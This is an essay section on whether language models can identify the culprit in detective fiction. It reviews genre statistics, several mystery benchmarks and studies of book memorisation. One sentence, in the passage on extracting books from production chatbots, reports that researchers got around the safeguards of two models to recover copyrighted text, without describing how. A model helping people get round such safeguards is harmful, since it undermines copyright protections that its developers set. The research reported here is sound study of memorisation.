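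*The Little Grey Cells* (Jackson, 2020) made that kind of comparison for 56 Christie novels. Jackson left out murder victims and recurring characters such as Captain Hastings, and treated everyone else as a suspect. He recorded each suspect's sex, occupation and whether they were related to a victim, then estimated how each attribute changes the odds of being the murderer.

Sex made almost no difference. (The p-value was 0.94, so a difference at least as large as the one he found would arise 94% of the time by chance.) Being related to a victim roughly doubled a character's odds of being the murderer (estimate 2.13, confidence interval 1.17 to 3.80). Police officers were less likely than other characters to be the murderer, while aristocrats and the wealthy were more likely.

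Jackson held back one novel, *Lord Edgware Dies*, to test his model. The killer is Lord Edgware's wife, Jane Wilkinson, and the model ranked her second, behind his daughter. That is a respectable result, but it is only one book, and Jackson says the model could not really distinguish between the characters.

Jackson's finding about sex doesn't refute the country-house rule, because he pooled all the settings. Women might be more likely to be the killer in country houses and less likely elsewhere. But his finding does show why counting killers is not enough. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Who Did What in Every Agatha Christie Murder Mystery Novel* (2020) found that her murderers are more often men, which is compatible with Jackson's result if her suspects are more often men too. For the wider genre, Lohr (2021), in *Statistics of Mystery Novels*, estimated from a random sample that 655 novels nominated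 for the Edgar, an American prize for mysteries, contain 960 male murderers and 297 female ones. A reader can't use those figures to judge how likely a particular man is to be the killer without knowing how many of the innocent suspects are men.

### What a cue is worth in bits

Suppose the country-house rule is correct, and three men and three women are under suspicion. A blind guess costs 2.58 bits. The rule gives the women 75% between them, or 25% each, and leaves each man with 8.3%. If a woman did it, the name costs 2 bits. If a man did it, the name costs 3.58. The average is:

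0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3.58 = 2.40 bits

The rule therefore saves 0.19 bits (calculated before rounding). Even that saving depends on the mix of suspects. With four women and two men, a blind guess already puts the chance of a female killer at 67%, so the rule saves only 0.02 bits. Jackson's finding about relatives saves about 0.10 bits if half the suspects are related to the victim.

Small reductions in uncertainty can add up when the cues concern different things. Suppose there are eight suspects, one for every combination of three features: male or female, relative or not, rich or poor. Each feature has its own cue, which is right 75% of the time, and the three cues are independent. Without the cues, the uncertainty about the culprit is 3 bits. Each cue reduces it by 0.19 bits, leaving 2.43. The suspect who matches all three cues has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

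Most of the panel's cues don't work like this, because setting, transport, cause of death and tone all concern the same feature, the killer's sex. They also overlap. People drive to country houses, so a book set in one will probably mention a lot of cars, and the cars add little information beyond the setting. A predictor that treats overlapping cues as independent will become far too confident. The table uses the three men and three women again, on the assumption that the extra cues only repeat the first.

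| What the predictor does | Average cost in bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 2.58 | 0 |
| Uses the country-house rule once | 2.40 | 0.19 |
| Counts the same information twice (90% on the women) | 2.53 | 0.06 |
| Counts it three times (96% on the women) | 2.83 | −0.24 |
| Knows the killer's sex for certain | 1.58 | 1.00 |

Jacob told the press that combining the cues lets a reader build a picture of the killer and discount suspects. If the cues overlap, a reader who combines them carelessly can become overconfident and predict the killer less well than someone who has never heard of the formula. Training would correct this mistake in a language model, because overconfidence raises its loss.

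The bottom row matters for Sutskever's argument because a system that could infer the killer's sex from the furniture and the vehicles would narrow the suspects to three, enough to meet his 2022 standard, without considering who had a motive. No cue that the panel or Jackson measured comes close to that, but they tested only features that a person thought of counting. A model trained on thousands of mysteries can pick up far more patterns, many of them too faint for a person to notice, and training rewards it for using any that lower the loss.

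### Perpetrators in CSI

An early experiment on television drama shows how well a system can score with little grasp of the plot. Frermann, Cohen and Lapata (2017), in *Whodunnit?*, trained a neural network on *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, an American series about forensic investigators in Las Vegas. They used 39 episodes containing 59 cases, most of them murders.

The network went through each script one sentence at a time and predicted whether the sentence mentioned the perpetrator. It was a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier sentences. It also received a frame of video and some of the soundtrack with each sentence. The researchers trained it on 53 cases and kept six for a final test. Three postgraduate students, who were not regular viewers, did the same task while watching the episodes for the first time.

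Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really mention the perpetrator. Recall is the share of the perpetrator's sentences that get flagged. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. On the six test cases the scores were:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence with a pronoun | 19.5 | 77.2 | 31.1 |
| Network without memory | 38.5 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| Recurrent network, script only | 36.9 | 50.4 | 42.3 |
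| Recurrent network, script, video and sound | 42.8 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
| People | 76.3 | 60.2 | 67.3 |

A rule that flags every "he", "you" and "mine" reaches an F1 of 31 without using any knowledge of crime. The network without memory judges each sentence alone, so it can't connect a clue to anything earlier, yet its score is within about six points of the best recurrent network with the same inputs. A system that cannot follow a story can therefore get most of the recurrent network's score.

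In the last tenth of an episode, the recurrent network's precision averaged 60%, compared with 85% for people. Frermann and colleagues call this encouraging, but *CSI* characters usually discuss the perpetrator at the end, so the network may have learned when to flag sentences rather than who was guilty. One episode distinguishes these explanations because the victim turns out to have killed himself, so there is no culprit. The human viewer suspected people at first, realised the truth about two-thirds of the way through, and flagged nothing after that. The network kept flagging sentences until the end, presumably because it had learned that the last scenes are about the culprit.

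This was a small network with very little training data, so its mistakes are no guide to what current models can do. The suicide episode is still a good kind of test, because the convention and the evidence support different answers.

In *Who killed Lilly Kane?*, Alaverdian, Gilroy and colleagues (2020) also tried to identify a killer from the relationships between characters. They used the first season of *Veronica Mars*, in which a teenage detective investigates her best friend's murder. They recorded 1,106 facts by hand, such as who is whose child and who threatened whom, and linked them into a network. They then withheld the fact that Aaron Echolls is a perpetrator, and a program estimated from the surrounding links that there was a 71% probability he was one.

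The program gave a similarly high probability to Logan Echolls, who is innocent of the murder. It ignored the type of relationship behind each link, so a friendship counted the same as a kidnapping. The facts also came from the whole season, including the solution, so the 71% figure is less impressive as a prediction.

Television viewers can also use casting as a clue, because a famous guest star in an apparently minor part attracts suspicion. A model given only the script can't use this clue. The *CSI* network could hardly have used it either, because its video features came from a system trained to classify objects, not to recognise actors.

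### Authors who write against the conventions

Defenders of Sutskever's argument can reply that mystery writers know the conventions too. Once readers rely on a convention to guess the killer, a writer who wants to surprise them has a reason to break it, and it stops working. On this view, following the clues is the only method that keeps working.

Christie thought about what her readers expected. In *The Murder at the Vicarage* (1930), as *Understanding Agatha Christie* notes, Miss Marple remarks that the culprit in books is always the most unlikely person. In her foreword to *Cards on the Table* (1936), quoted in Ah Sweet Mystery's *The Poirot Project* (2024), Christie wrote that readers think they only need to "spot the least likely person to have committed the crime", and that nine times out of ten they are right. She warned them that this book was different, with four suspects, any of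 whom might have done it.

If the least likely person really were guilty nine times out of ten, the rule would reduce the information needed to identify the culprit among six suspects from 2.58 bits to 0.70, about ten times the reduction from the country-house rule. Christie was surely exaggerating. The rule is also less of a shortcut than it looks, because a reader has to follow the plot well enough to see who seems least likely.

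Breaking a convention doesn't always make a book less predictable. If writers learned of the country-house rule and responded by making the killer a man in 75% of country houses, a reader who noticed could reverse the rule and save the same 0.19 bits. "The least likely person" is a reversal of this kind that began as a surprise and is now something readers expect. To make a cue useless, a writer has to make the two outcomes equally likely, as Christie tried to do with her four suspects.

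Christie's servants offer a partial check on whether she wrote against expectations. A reader who trusted Van Dine's rule against guilty servants would suspect every butler and maid less. In Jackson's data, the odds of being the killer were 1.82 times as high for servants (including secretaries) as for characters with no obvious occupation. The confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 3.80, so there may be no real effect. But the figures don't support ignoring Christie's servants, and a predictor that ruled them out would sometimes be badly wrong.

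The reply is weaker for patterns the writer doesn't know about. Christie could decide to avoid guilty doctors, but she would have found it much harder to control how negative her adjectives were each time a guilty woman appeared. She also can't respond to discoveries made after her death, so a model trained on her novels can exploit a regularity in them indefinitely. Fair play also restricts writers, since it requires a culprit whom readers have met early and had some reason to overlook.

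A second reply is that people use conventions too, and nobody concludes that they don't understand novels. That is fair, but people also show their understanding in other ways, such as explaining the solution or noticing a hole in it. A correct guess alone is no better evidence of understanding from a person than from a model. Christie jokes about this in *Cards on the Table*, where Ariadne Oliver, a crime writer who believes in female intuition, picks the right murderer on her first guess, without evidence. If only the name counted, she would beat Poirot, who has to investigate before he names anyone.

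### What knowledge of a genre is knowledge of

A reader who can use conventions well does understand something. Christie said she started with the wish to deceive and worked backward. Someone who knows this, and knows which characters her readers tended to trust, has learned facts about a real author and her audience. A model that predicts her endings this way may have a good grasp of how people write detective stories.

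Knowing the genre's conventions can be a poor guide to real crime. None of the murderers in the books that Lohr read got away with it, whereas American police cleared only 54% of homicides in 2020. A model that had learned the genre would correctly predict that the detective's final accusation is right, but it would make serious errors if it applied the same rule to real police.

Some cues are both genre conventions and evidence within the story. Relatives of the victim are more likely to be the killer in Christie's novels partly because they stand to inherit, which is a motive Poirot would investigate. If a model names the nephew, we can't tell from the name alone whether it relied on how often Christie makes relatives the killer or on the nephew's need for money. The country-house rule is more purely a convention, because living in a country house doesn't make women more likely to commit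 murder.

Changing the story could distinguish a reader who follows the clues from one who relies on the country-house rule. Suppose an editor rewrote *Ackroyd* so that Sheppard reached the gates in five minutes, the armchair never moved and Parker really made the telephone call, but Ackroyd still died at Fernly Park. The first reader would become much less suspicious of Sheppard, while the second would see no reason to change any of the probabilities. If the editor instead left the clues alone and moved the murder to a London flat, only the second reader would have to reconsider the suspects.

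## Whole novels with the names changed: reasoning or memory?

A model may also name the right murderer from memory, especially if the mystery is old and study guides and reviews give away its ending. Rewriting the clues would reveal this, but each novel would take a skilled editor a lot of work. Changing the characters' names is much easier because a program can do it. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, tried this on a collection of classic mysteries.

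### The WhoDunIt benchmark

WhoDunIt, a benchmark inspired by Sutskever's conversation with Huang, tests how well models can read a mystery and name the culprit. The texts come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. The published dataset covers 78 titles, from ten-page short stories to the 430-page *Crime and Punishment*. More than half are by Conan Doyle, and *Ackroyd* is among the others. For most of the stories, Gupta took the culprit's identity from study-guide services such as CliffsNotes, and he read the rest.

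The models received the stories in five versions:

- with the original names
- with the names swapped around within the same story
- with names from the Harry Potter books
- with names of Hollywood celebrities
- with names of Bollywood celebrities

Gupta tested three OpenAI models with four prompts. One asked only for the culprit, one also told the model to check its answer, one told it to reason step by step, and one gave both instructions. Each model answered ten times for every combination of story, version and prompt, and Gupta used its most frequent answer.

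Overall, GPT-4-turbo named the right culprit 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o-mini 74.1%. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy, but adding a check to it made little difference. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on longer texts, while the two larger models declined only slightly. The study used only short and medium-length stories because the models could take in a limited amount of text, so the high scores don't cover the longest novels.

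In the results section, Gupta charts the accuracy for each version and describes the pattern in words. The models did best with the original names and noticeably worse with swapped names. Results for all three sets of famous names fell in between. According to the abstract, however, widely recognised names cause the largest losses. The analysis below follows the results section because it is more detailed.

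These scores are high for a task that many human readers fail, but the text given to the models probably included the solution. Gupta does not mention removing the endings, and prints passages from the dataset in which Holmes exposes the culprit. A model given such a passage can find and copy the name without having to predict it.

If the models had memorized the endings, their errors are more informative than their successes. GPT-4o-mini got about a quarter of its answers wrong, which suggests that it often lost track of a long story. But some of these errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. In Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze", a racehorse kills its trainer, John Straker, who was trying to lame it, and Holmes identifies the horse as the murderer. The benchmark's answer is Straker, so a model that answered "the horse" would be marked wrong.

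### What renaming leaves in place

The purpose of new names is to break the link between a story and a remembered answer. If accuracy had collapsed, that would have been strong evidence that the models were reciting the original names. A small drop shows that they were mostly doing something else, but there are several things they could have been doing:

| How a model gets the name | With original names | With new names |
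|---|---|---|
| Recites the murderer's name from memory | Right | Wrong |
| Remembers the plot and finds who now plays that part | Right | Right |
| Copies the name from the reveal | Right | Right |
| Infers the culprit from the clues | Right | Right |

Renaming catches only the first method. Suppose a program renames Dr. Sheppard to Dr. Lupin and Poirot to Hagrid. The narrator is still a village doctor who lives with his sister, and somebody still stabs a rich man in his study after the evening post arrives. A model that recognises the book and remembers that the narrator is the murderer only has to find the doctor's new name in the text, which takes some reading comprehension but no detective work.

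WhoDunIt's renamed copies are particularly easy to recognise because the program left the titles in place. The renamed versions of *A Study in Scarlet* still begin with the title and "By A. Conan Doyle", and the first chapter heading still includes the surname Holmes. The program also replaced names word by word, so Sherlock Holmes is called Platform Beasts in the Harry Potter version of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The murderer in *A Study in Scarlet* becomes Dungbomb Secrets. Using such names is a poor way to test whether a model can ignore what it learned about famous characters.

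Memory could also explain why swapped names were the hardest. In Conan Doyle's "The Naval Treaty", Joseph Harrison steals a secret document. The swapped version names the thief Annie Hudson and gives Sherlock Holmes the first name Joseph. A model that vaguely remembered that Joseph did it would accuse the detective. Hollywood names couldn't mislead it this way, because they don't appear in the original story. Gupta suggests instead that familiar celebrity names help the models, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Swapping doesn't always remove the answer. James Ryder, the thief in "The Adventure of the Blue Carbuncle", becomes Windigate Ryder, so a model that remembered only his surname would still be right.

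### How researchers measure memory of a book

In an early test, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023, *Speak, Memory*) took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names. They blanked out the name and asked the model to fill it in. In one passage, somebody wearing a hat comes through a door with a cup of tea, and the answer is Gerty. Nothing in the passage points to Gerty, so a model is unlikely to get this right unless it has seen the book. One of the researchers tried the test and scored 0%, and always answering "Mary" would score 0.6%.

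GPT-4 scored 72% on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and 59% on *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. WhoDunIt uses *The Hound* and several stories from *The Adventures*. On a sample of mystery and crime novels published since 1928, GPT-4 averaged 2.9%. How well it knew an older book was closely related to how often passages from the book appeared on the web.

A second experiment in the same study shows how recognising a book can replace inference. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage and asked when the book was first published. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books it had memorised best, and 14.5 years for the 10% it had memorised least. A reader can estimate a date from clues such as aeroplanes or old-fashioned pronouns, but an error as small as 0.6 years suggests that GPT-4 identified the book and recalled the date. A model can recall the murderer's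 identity in the same way.

Masking the names in a novel makes it harder for a model to recognise, but doesn't prevent recognition. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models for the title and author of passages from 20 popular novels, averaging about 65 tokens each. The models were right 63.8% of the time, but only 33.6% when the character's name was masked. A renamed novel of 100,000 tokens contains over 1,500 passages of that length, and each gives the model another chance to recognise the book.

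The researchers then machine-translated the passages into six languages in which nobody had published these novels, including Yoruba and Tahitian, this time keeping the character names. GPT-4o still identified the book 69.4% of the time. The models scored close to zero on books published in 2024, so they were not simply guessing from the style.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose internal numbers are public to see how much of the exact wording of 200 books they could reproduce. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

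This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a probability of 0.1% for 50 tokens in a row means a total surprisal of only about 10 bits, or 0.2 bits per token. To check that a model would not reach it by luck, Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on novels published after Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was trained. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, even the most predictable passage had a surprisal of about 1 bit per token.

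Most of the models tested had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a large collection of books, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It could reproduce almost the whole Harry Potter book from just the first few words. An average over many books therefore doesn't show whether a model has memorised a particular mystery.

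Some commercial chatbots can do the same. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Both complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around safeguards in the other two. Most attempts on other books in copyright recovered 10% or less. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained.

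These figures understate how much of the stories the models have memorized. Output that didn't match a book's wording often still contained the right characters and events. GPT-4.1 reproduced no long passage of *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote a version of the opening in which the right character fights the right monsters in the snow. A model needs only the plot to name a culprit from memory, so it may be able to do this even for a mystery that scores close to zero on a test of exact wording.

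### DetectiveQA: stopping before the answer

DetectiveQA, an earlier benchmark, avoids WhoDunIt's main weakness by cutting each novel off before the answer appears. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024) also cite Sutskever's example as their inspiration in *DETECTIVE QA*. They wanted novels that readers could solve by reasoning, but thought that many detective novels put storytelling first. So they chose books from what critics call the orthodox school, which centers on logical puzzles and plays fair with the reader.

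The benchmark has 1,200 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, each with four options and an accompanying text that averages 118,000 tokens. A language model first summarised each novel and extracted the detective's reasoning. Human annotators then wrote questions based on that reasoning and checked its steps against the text. They marked each step as either evidence, with the number of the paragraph where it appears, or an inference by the detective. An answer takes 8.5 steps on average.

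One question, from a Christie novel, is why Miss Sainsbury Seale disappeared. The options are that she left voluntarily, met an untimely end, eloped, or lost her memory. In their reasoning steps, the annotators note that she left her luggage behind, which doesn't look like a voluntary departure, and that she had arranged to see a friend that evening and would normally have been back by then. They conclude that she met an untimely end. But a reader who knows only that this is a murder mystery could easily choose the same option.

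The models answered the questions under two main conditions. In one, they had the novel up to the point where the answer appears. In the other, they had only its title and author. They received one score for correct answers and another for reasoning, which is the share of the annotators' steps that appear in the model's explanation. GPT-4 did the counting and agreed with human judges 92% of the time. These are the scores for six of the ten models, in per cent:

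| | Answers with the novel | Answers without it | Reasoning with the novel | Reasoning without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.0 | 23.4 | 37.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.0 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 11.0 |
| KimiChat | 64.1 | 45.1 | 27.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 40.6 | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 41.7 | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 8.1 |

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The differences between the columns matter more here.

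Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right, and GPT-4 got 43.2% right without the novel. If it could answer some questions correctly without guessing and chose at random on the rest, it could answer about 24% this way without the novel and 65% with it. So more than a third of the answers it seemed to get from reading were available to it without the text.

The small models' results suggest that memory doesn't explain all of this. Qwen2.5-7B answered 40.6% of the questions correctly without the novel, almost as many as GPT-4, although small models generally memorise much less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, memorised far less of the books that Cooper and colleagues studied than the 70B version did. Much of the advantage over random guessing probably comes from options that are easy to guess, as in the Sainsbury Seale question. Giving the models the questions without the title and author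 would help to separate the effect of memory from that of easy guesses.

Xu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not a serious problem, because the models seldom did better on a question without the novel than with it. That comparison shows that the text helps, but not how. The text may supply clues, or it may help a model recognise the plot and remember the solution, since 100,000 tokens of a story are a much stronger reminder than its title. (For Llama 3.1 8B the novel was actually a hindrance, because it could hardly find any evidence in texts of more than 100,000 tokens.)

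The gap between answer and reasoning scores is large for nearly every model. Claude 3 Opus chose the right option 82% of the time but gave only 37% of the annotators' steps. It may have reached many answers by a shortcut, or it may have reasoned well but explained itself briefly. A model that mentions only the three decisive clues out of eight or nine steps scores about 35%. A high reasoning score would also be hard to interpret, because the detective explains the solution at the end of the book, and a model that has memorised the ending may be able to recite the explanation along with the culprit's name.

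### Getting more from published novels

A better test would combine the strengths of these studies by using novels published after the model's training, stopping before the reveal, and offering no list of suggestive options. If the novels had to be older, researchers could first ask the model to identify each renamed book, then compare its accuracy on the mysteries it identified with its accuracy on the rest. Equal accuracy on both would be good evidence that memory of the plot did not explain the model's correct answers. A new novel remains useful only until the next model is trained on it or its reviews. This is one reason researchers also use purpose-built mysteries, or a detective board game, as Leelawat and Griffin (2026) did in *Watson & Holmes*.

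Even in this test, a model could guess the culprit from the conventions of the genre instead of reasoning from the clues. The model would also be answering a question as an assistant, whereas Sutskever's example is about predicting the next word.

Memory does weaken his argument when the book is famous, because training rewards a model as much for recalling the last page of *Ackroyd* as for following the clues. But remembering one ending doesn't help a model with a mystery it has never seen. Models also memorize little of most books, as Cooper and colleagues found, so in most mysteries they have to predict the name in some other way. They are most likely to remember the old, popular books that are easiest to turn into a benchmark because they are free to copy and their solutions are widely available.

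## Puzzles written to be solved: models against human readers

Short mysteries written as puzzles have two advantages over published novels as tests. Many people have already tried to solve some of them, so researchers can compare models' scores with human scores. Researchers can also write new puzzles whose solutions no model has seen. In tests of this kind since 2022, models have gone from scoring barely above chance to outscoring most of the people they were compared with.

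### True Detective

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) uses 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where professional and aspiring authors post short mysteries for readers to solve. The puzzles average about 1,200 words and suit readers aged roughly 11 to 14. Nearly all have four or five possible answers, so random guessing would get 24% right. At the end of a story, a character typically announces that they know who did it, and readers have to choose an answer before they can see the explanation.

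An average of almost 2,000 people had tried each puzzle, and 47% of first attempts were right. The site's ten best solvers got 80% to 90%. An ordinary attentive reader would probably score between the two, because the 47% may include people who clicked carelessly, while the top ten are the best of many thousands and have had a lot of practice.

Del and Fishel tested the models under three conditions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

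| | Answering at once | After written reasoning | Given the author's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 29 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 38 | 83 |

GPT-3.5 is an improved GPT-3, and the row shows the better of two versions. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it scored three points above chance, and random guessing on 191 puzzles would do at least that well about one time in six. The low score suggests that GPT-4 had not memorised the answers, although the puzzles were online. GPT-4 did better when it wrote out its reasoning, but it still scored below the average visitor to the site.

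The large improvement came when the researchers added the author's explanation of the solution. GPT-4 did well with this explanation but badly when it had to find the argument itself. In one explanation, everybody looks at one of the girls, the detective tells her, "So, you must have the egg", and she then offers the golden egg to a friend. The model only has to pick out her name, which is easier than Sutskever's example, where the detective has not yet said who did it.

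### Who has the golden egg?

That explanation belongs to "The Easter Egg Mystery" by Tom Fowler, which Del and Fishel print in full. About 61% of people solved it. Karen is helping to run an Easter egg hunt in a field behind a church, and she has hidden a golden egg behind an old oak in the far left corner. Only she and her friend Karla know where it is. One of five children finds it, and Karen has to guess which. The story says this about them:

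| Child | During the hunt |
|---|---|
| Cole | Stays at the shrubbery in the middle of the field |
| Rachel | Goes back to the rock pile, to the right of the shrubbery |
| Justin | Spends the whole hunt in a sand pit in the far right corner |
| Anna | Gets upset at finding so few eggs, then stays close to Karla |
| Lizzie | Gets a warning from Karla about dead branches on the oak |

The decisive clue is the warning, because it puts Lizzie at the oak. Fowler presents it as a remark about safety, without mentioning the egg. The reader has to connect the warning with the hiding place, which came up several paragraphs earlier.

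The distractions point to other children. Rachel tells her mother she bets she will find the golden egg at the rock pile, so a system that chose the child mentioned closest to the words "golden egg" might well choose her. Karen ruffles Justin's hair just as she announces that she knows the answer. Karen also went indoors during the hunt and could have missed something, but Karla confirms that none of the children crossed the field while Karen was away.

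The clues don't strictly prove the solution. The story leaves out where Anna was before she got upset, and one of her few eggs could have been the golden one. Karen rules her out because a child who had found the prize would hardly be so miserable. Choosing the explanation that best fits all the facts is called abduction, and Del and Fishel built their benchmark to test it. Even for this simple puzzle, a reader needs to know something about fields, trees and how disappointed children behave.

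### Mysteries built from means, motive and opportunity

Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MuSR*, generated 250 new murder mysteries of about 900 words each, so no model could have remembered the endings when they ran their tests. (They then published the stories, so later models may have seen them.) The method starts from the solution:

1. A program creates two suspects and chooses one at random as the murderer.
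2. It gives the murderer a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of these, plus an odd habit that has nothing to do with the crime.
3. GPT-4 expands each item into a tree of smaller facts. "Mackenzie owns nunchaku", for example, rests on his buying a pair, on the police finding a pair in his house, and on the common-sense rule that people usually own what they buy and keep.
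4. GPT-4 writes a chapter about each suspect from the smallest facts. It leaves out the common-sense rules, which readers must supply.

A filter rejects facts that give too much away, such as any that use the word "motive". The average mystery takes about ten steps of reasoning.

In one of the stories, somebody kills a young man called Mack with nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site. The evidence is as follows:

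| | Mackenzie | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Bought nunchaku and trains with them | None |
| Motive | Mack became team captain instead of him | Mack mocked her religion |
| Opportunity | Admits that he was at the site | Travelled there with Mack |
| Odd habit | None | Cleans the car obsessively |

Nothing connects Ana with the weapon, so the answer is Mackenzie. But in the story his nunchaku were also covered in dust, which in a detective novel would suggest that nobody had used them recently. The answer follows from the text only if the reader accepts the rule that the murderer is the suspect with all three items.

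This raises the question of whether a fixed checklist would solve these mysteries. Sprague and colleagues tried it by asking GPT-4 separately about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. A program then chose the suspect with more items, or picked at random if they were tied. The table compares this with other ways of using GPT-4, and with people:

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 |
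| GPT-4, given only the story and the question | 64.8 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 65.6 |
| GPT-4, also told the rule | 80.4 |
| GPT-4, told the rule and shown a solved example | 86.0 |
| Checklist | 77.6 |
| Checklist with a solved example | 86.0 |
| People, told the rule | 94.1 |

The human score is the majority vote of three people on each of 34 mysteries. Some of these people co-wrote the paper, but the best solver was a student who did not know how the stories had been made.

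The checklist did about as well as letting GPT-4 reason about the whole story, so the final step in these mysteries is little more than counting. A perfect reader with a checklist would solve every correctly written mystery, because the program chose the murderer by the same checklist. The reader still has to complete it, for example by realising that somebody who trains with nunchaku can probably get hold of a pair. This tests comprehension, but it is easier than *Ackroyd*, where several people need money and could have reached the study. A checklist wouldn't show why the murderer there needed the body to be found early or needed a high-backed chair.

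Telling GPT-4 the rule improved its score by about 15 points, whereas telling it to think step by step made almost no difference. The rule describes how the program builds stories, not what happened to Mack, which means much of the improvement came from knowing a convention. Clearing whoever behaves strangely may be an even easier shortcut, because only innocent suspects get an irrelevant odd habit. A system that learned to do this could do well without checking who had the weapon. Sprague and colleagues tested a different shortcut, choosing the suspect with the longest chapter, and it did no better than chance.

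GPT-4 wrote all these stories, but even with the rule it got a fifth of them wrong. This is a small example of how predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

### Watson & Holmes

Newer models still made many errors on some detective tasks. *TurnaboutLLM* (2025) tested models on scenes from detective video games in which the player must find evidence that contradicts a witness. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, was right 46% of the time.

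The clearest comparison with people comes from Leelawat and Griffin, who adapted the board game Watson & Holmes. Its publisher does not distribute the cases digitally, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A player reads an introduction and the questions to answer, then visits about 15 locations in any order, reading a short text with possible clues at each. After the introduction and every visit, the player answers the questions in their own words.

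One question in the game's tutorial case is how John Bont died. He has foam around his mouth, a puncture wound in his chest and a small red stain on his shirt, and somebody has recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is so bitter that he would have noticed it in food or tea. The answer is that somebody injected it, and a list of suspects would not help a player to guess this.

The experiment used 11 cases averaging 2,900 words, with 37 questions in all. The human players were five computer science students at University College London, who were paid and typically spent about an hour on each case. GPT-4.1 marked the answers from 0 to 3. In a trial on sample answers, it gave the same mark as a human marker 87% of the time, about as often as two human markers agreed.

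The table shows the average mark over the whole case and the average mark for the final answers. The percentile estimates how a player would rank among students like these five, based on the average of the two marks.

| | Whole case | Final answers | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 15 |
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 53 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 88 |
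| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.47 | 2.14 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 98 |

OpenAI's models went from well below the average student to above the best one in the 15 months between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half of the improvement during 2025 to steady progress and the other half to reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer.

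The percentiles are rough because they come from only five people. The 95% confidence interval is 86 to 100 for GPT-5 and 0 to 91 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's final answers were only slightly better than the best student's. Most of its lead came from finding the answers earlier in the case.

GPT-5 was already ahead of the average student after the introduction, before anyone had visited a location. Leelawat and Griffin describe its early answers as bold leaps supported by several slight clues that people easily miss. But a model that has read many Victorian detective stories could also make good early guesses from the conventions of the genre, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Later locations provide the evidence missing from the introduction, and GPT-5 kept its lead to the end.

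GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the two models Leelawat and Griffin studied most closely, did worse relative to people on longer cases. The longest case had only 4,000 words, and a novel can easily be 20 times as long. Even so, the researchers expected the best models to reach the highest achievable score by the end of 2026, after which the game would no longer distinguish between them.

### Choosing the evidence

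Naming the culprit correctly doesn't show which clues a model used. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) therefore asks models to select the sentences that serve as evidence, as well as the people involved in the crime. It uses two new Chinese mysteries by professional writers, with every sentence numbered. Before writing each story, the writers chose its key clues, and they then made them inconspicuous.

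In the second story, a man called Geng Baishun injures his left leg in a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. People normally hold a crutch on the side opposite the injury. He is faking, and he needs the crutch for something else. The fight seems to explain the crutch, so readers have little reason to reconsider it. Models selected the sentence about the crutch in only 6 of 37 usable attempts, and in all six they also named Geng as a participant.

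The overall results were poor. The eight models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each tried the second story five times. In 31 of the 37 attempts, they named the same three people, all innocent according to the answer key. A model named real culprits without also accusing an innocent person in only one attempt, and it found two of the three. Finding clues did not guarantee a correct answer. In one attempt, Kimi K3 selected ten of the 20 key sentences, the most of any attempt, but all five people it named were innocent.

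Models also seemed to prefer incriminating evidence. Of two neighbouring sentences, one casts suspicion and the other provides an alibi. Models selected the first 25 times and never selected the second. This would be a serious weakness if it happened in many stories, because a detective has to eliminate suspects as well as accuse them. But the alibi covers the suspect only "most of the time", and the instructions asked for sentences relevant to the motive, the method or the participants' identity. A reader could reasonably think an innocent man's alibi was relevant to none of these.

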